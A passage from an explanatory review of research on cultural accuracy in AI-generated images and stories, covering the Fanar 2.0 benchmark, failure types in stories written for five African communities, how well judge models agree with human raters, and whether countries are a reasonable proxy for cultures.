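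Not all stereotypes are demeaning. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but called none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealized picture to attract tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% of its images demeaning, and one member worried that they would keep tourists away. A checklist item such as "contains no stereotypes" would not distinguish demeaning stereotypes from others.

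### Newer generators

There is little evidence about generators from 2026. The closest is a test in *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on Qatar's national AI platform. The team further trained the open generator Flux-schnell on about 480,000 images chosen for their Arab and Islamic content. They then wrote 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic life and had Gemini score the generated images from 0 to 100. The cultural compliance score combines scores for clothing and modesty, Islamic context, and Arab culture.

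| Generator | Instruction following | Cultural compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.9 | 85.2 |
| Fanar ImageGen 2.0 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| Qwen | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| Flux-schnell | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| Fanar ImageGen 1.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |

ChatGPT scored almost 12 points lower on cultural compliance than on following instructions. That fits the pattern of generators meeting stated requirements but missing unstated ones, although the gap may instead come from Gemini using the two scales differently.

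Fanar's 0.3-point lead over ChatGPT in cultural compliance is too small to show that it is better. Abbas and colleagues report an error of less than 0.1, but they estimated it by repeating the judging, so it leaves out variation from the choice of prompts. If the gap between the two generators varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.6. The team also used this benchmark to guide its training decisions, which tends to favor its own generator. Fanar's gain of 6.6 points over Flux-schnell is much larger and suggests that the extra training changed the images in ways that Gemini scores higher.

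The images Gemini scores highly may not be the ones every community wants. Abbas and colleagues count it as a success that Fanar more reliably shows men in Arab settings wearing a thobe (a long robe) and a ghutra (a headscarf). That suits Qatar, where many men wear them every day, but it would suit Beirut much less, where at least one of the benchmark's prompts is set. Kiden and colleagues' evaluators disliked this sort of default when it was applied to their own countries.

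### Stories for five African communities

Text can fail in the same ways. Ochieng and colleagues had seven language models write short stories about living with diabetes, each for a character from one of five communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Luo and Kikuyu in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English. Every story had four paragraphs, and the image generator FLUX.1 Kontext illustrated each one.

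Nineteen people from these communities marked the words and parts of images that affected whether a story felt right. They judged 86% of the marked passages of text to fit their culture, but only 74% of the marked parts of images. They also scored each of the 199 stories from 0 to 100 and discussed them in groups. The researchers identified eight kinds of failure from these discussions:

- Substitution: sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories for three communities outside Zimbabwe.
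- Hallucination: one story described umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food.
- Forced insertion: a Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details came from elsewhere.
- Norm violation: a character wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a Xichangana participant called disrespectful.
- Register conflation: the Portuguese was fluent, but its verb forms were typical of Brazil rather than Mozambique.
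- Inconsistency between the text and the image.
- Stereotyping.
- Omission: nothing was wrong, but the story could have been about anyone.

A program that checks for Portuguese would pass the story with Brazilian verb forms. Telling a model which language to write in doesn't specify which variety the reader expects. Counting cultural references wouldn't work either, because a model can force in more references without making the story fit better.

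Five judge models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. The table shows how closely people agreed with each other, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), and how closely each judge's scores correlated with people's average score.

| Community | Agreement between people | Judges' correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
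| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

Disagreement between people can't explain all of the judges' errors. AmaXhosa participants agreed with one another about as much as Luo participants did, yet the judges' scores correlated closely with the Luo scores and hardly at all with the AmaXhosa scores. With only about 40 stories per community, the correlations are imprecise, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

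The judges also scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than people did, who gave them an average of 24.5. But two of the judges, GPT-5.5 and Kimi, scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than people did. A correction that worked for one community would therefore make the scores for another less accurate.

### Are countries a good stand-in for cultures?

Most of these tests use countries to represent cultures. Nayak and colleagues defend this as practical because people in a country share much everyday knowledge, and because the Cultural Atlas and the pool of annotators are both organized by country. They acknowledge that it can hide minorities and diaspora communities.

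The objection to using countries is strongest where one country contains several cultures. Luo and Kikuyu people both live in Kenya, and a single test of judge models on "Kenyan" stories would have averaged a very good result for one group with a mediocre result for the other. Johnson and colleagues held separate workshops for Kerala and Tamil Nadu because people in one Indian state may not recognize objects from a neighboring state.

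A national group can approve an image that misrepresents its own culture. When Gemini generated an image of a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, the only Swiss German in Kiden and colleagues' group objected, while the French-speaking Swiss members didn't notice the mistake.

Members of smaller groups still disagree, though. Johnson and colleagues' participants came from specific communities and still disagreed about a third of the images. In Kiden and colleagues' study, the two groups with the highest agreement, from Ireland and Pakistan, each consisted of women of similar ages. They may have agreed more because the groups didn't include the people who would have objected.

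Filtering for agreement has a similar effect. *NormViz* (2026) had 212 people from 16 countries check 8,456 pairs of images depicting social norms, and kept only 38.6%. Pairs were dropped for several reasons, including a poor match with the prompt and annotators' failure to reach a majority on whether an image was appropriate. The remaining pairs make a cleaner test of a judge model, but they leave out the cases that divide people.

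Whether annotators can be chosen by country alone depends on the prompt. People from across China can probably tell baozi from dumplings, so annotators from anywhere in the country should be adequate for that prompt. For a ceremony in KwaZulu-Natal, annotators should know the province, which not all South Africans do. Some prompts have no single group of suitable judges. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) tests images that combine people and landmarks from different cultures, and someone who can spot mistakes in one part of such an image may miss them in another.
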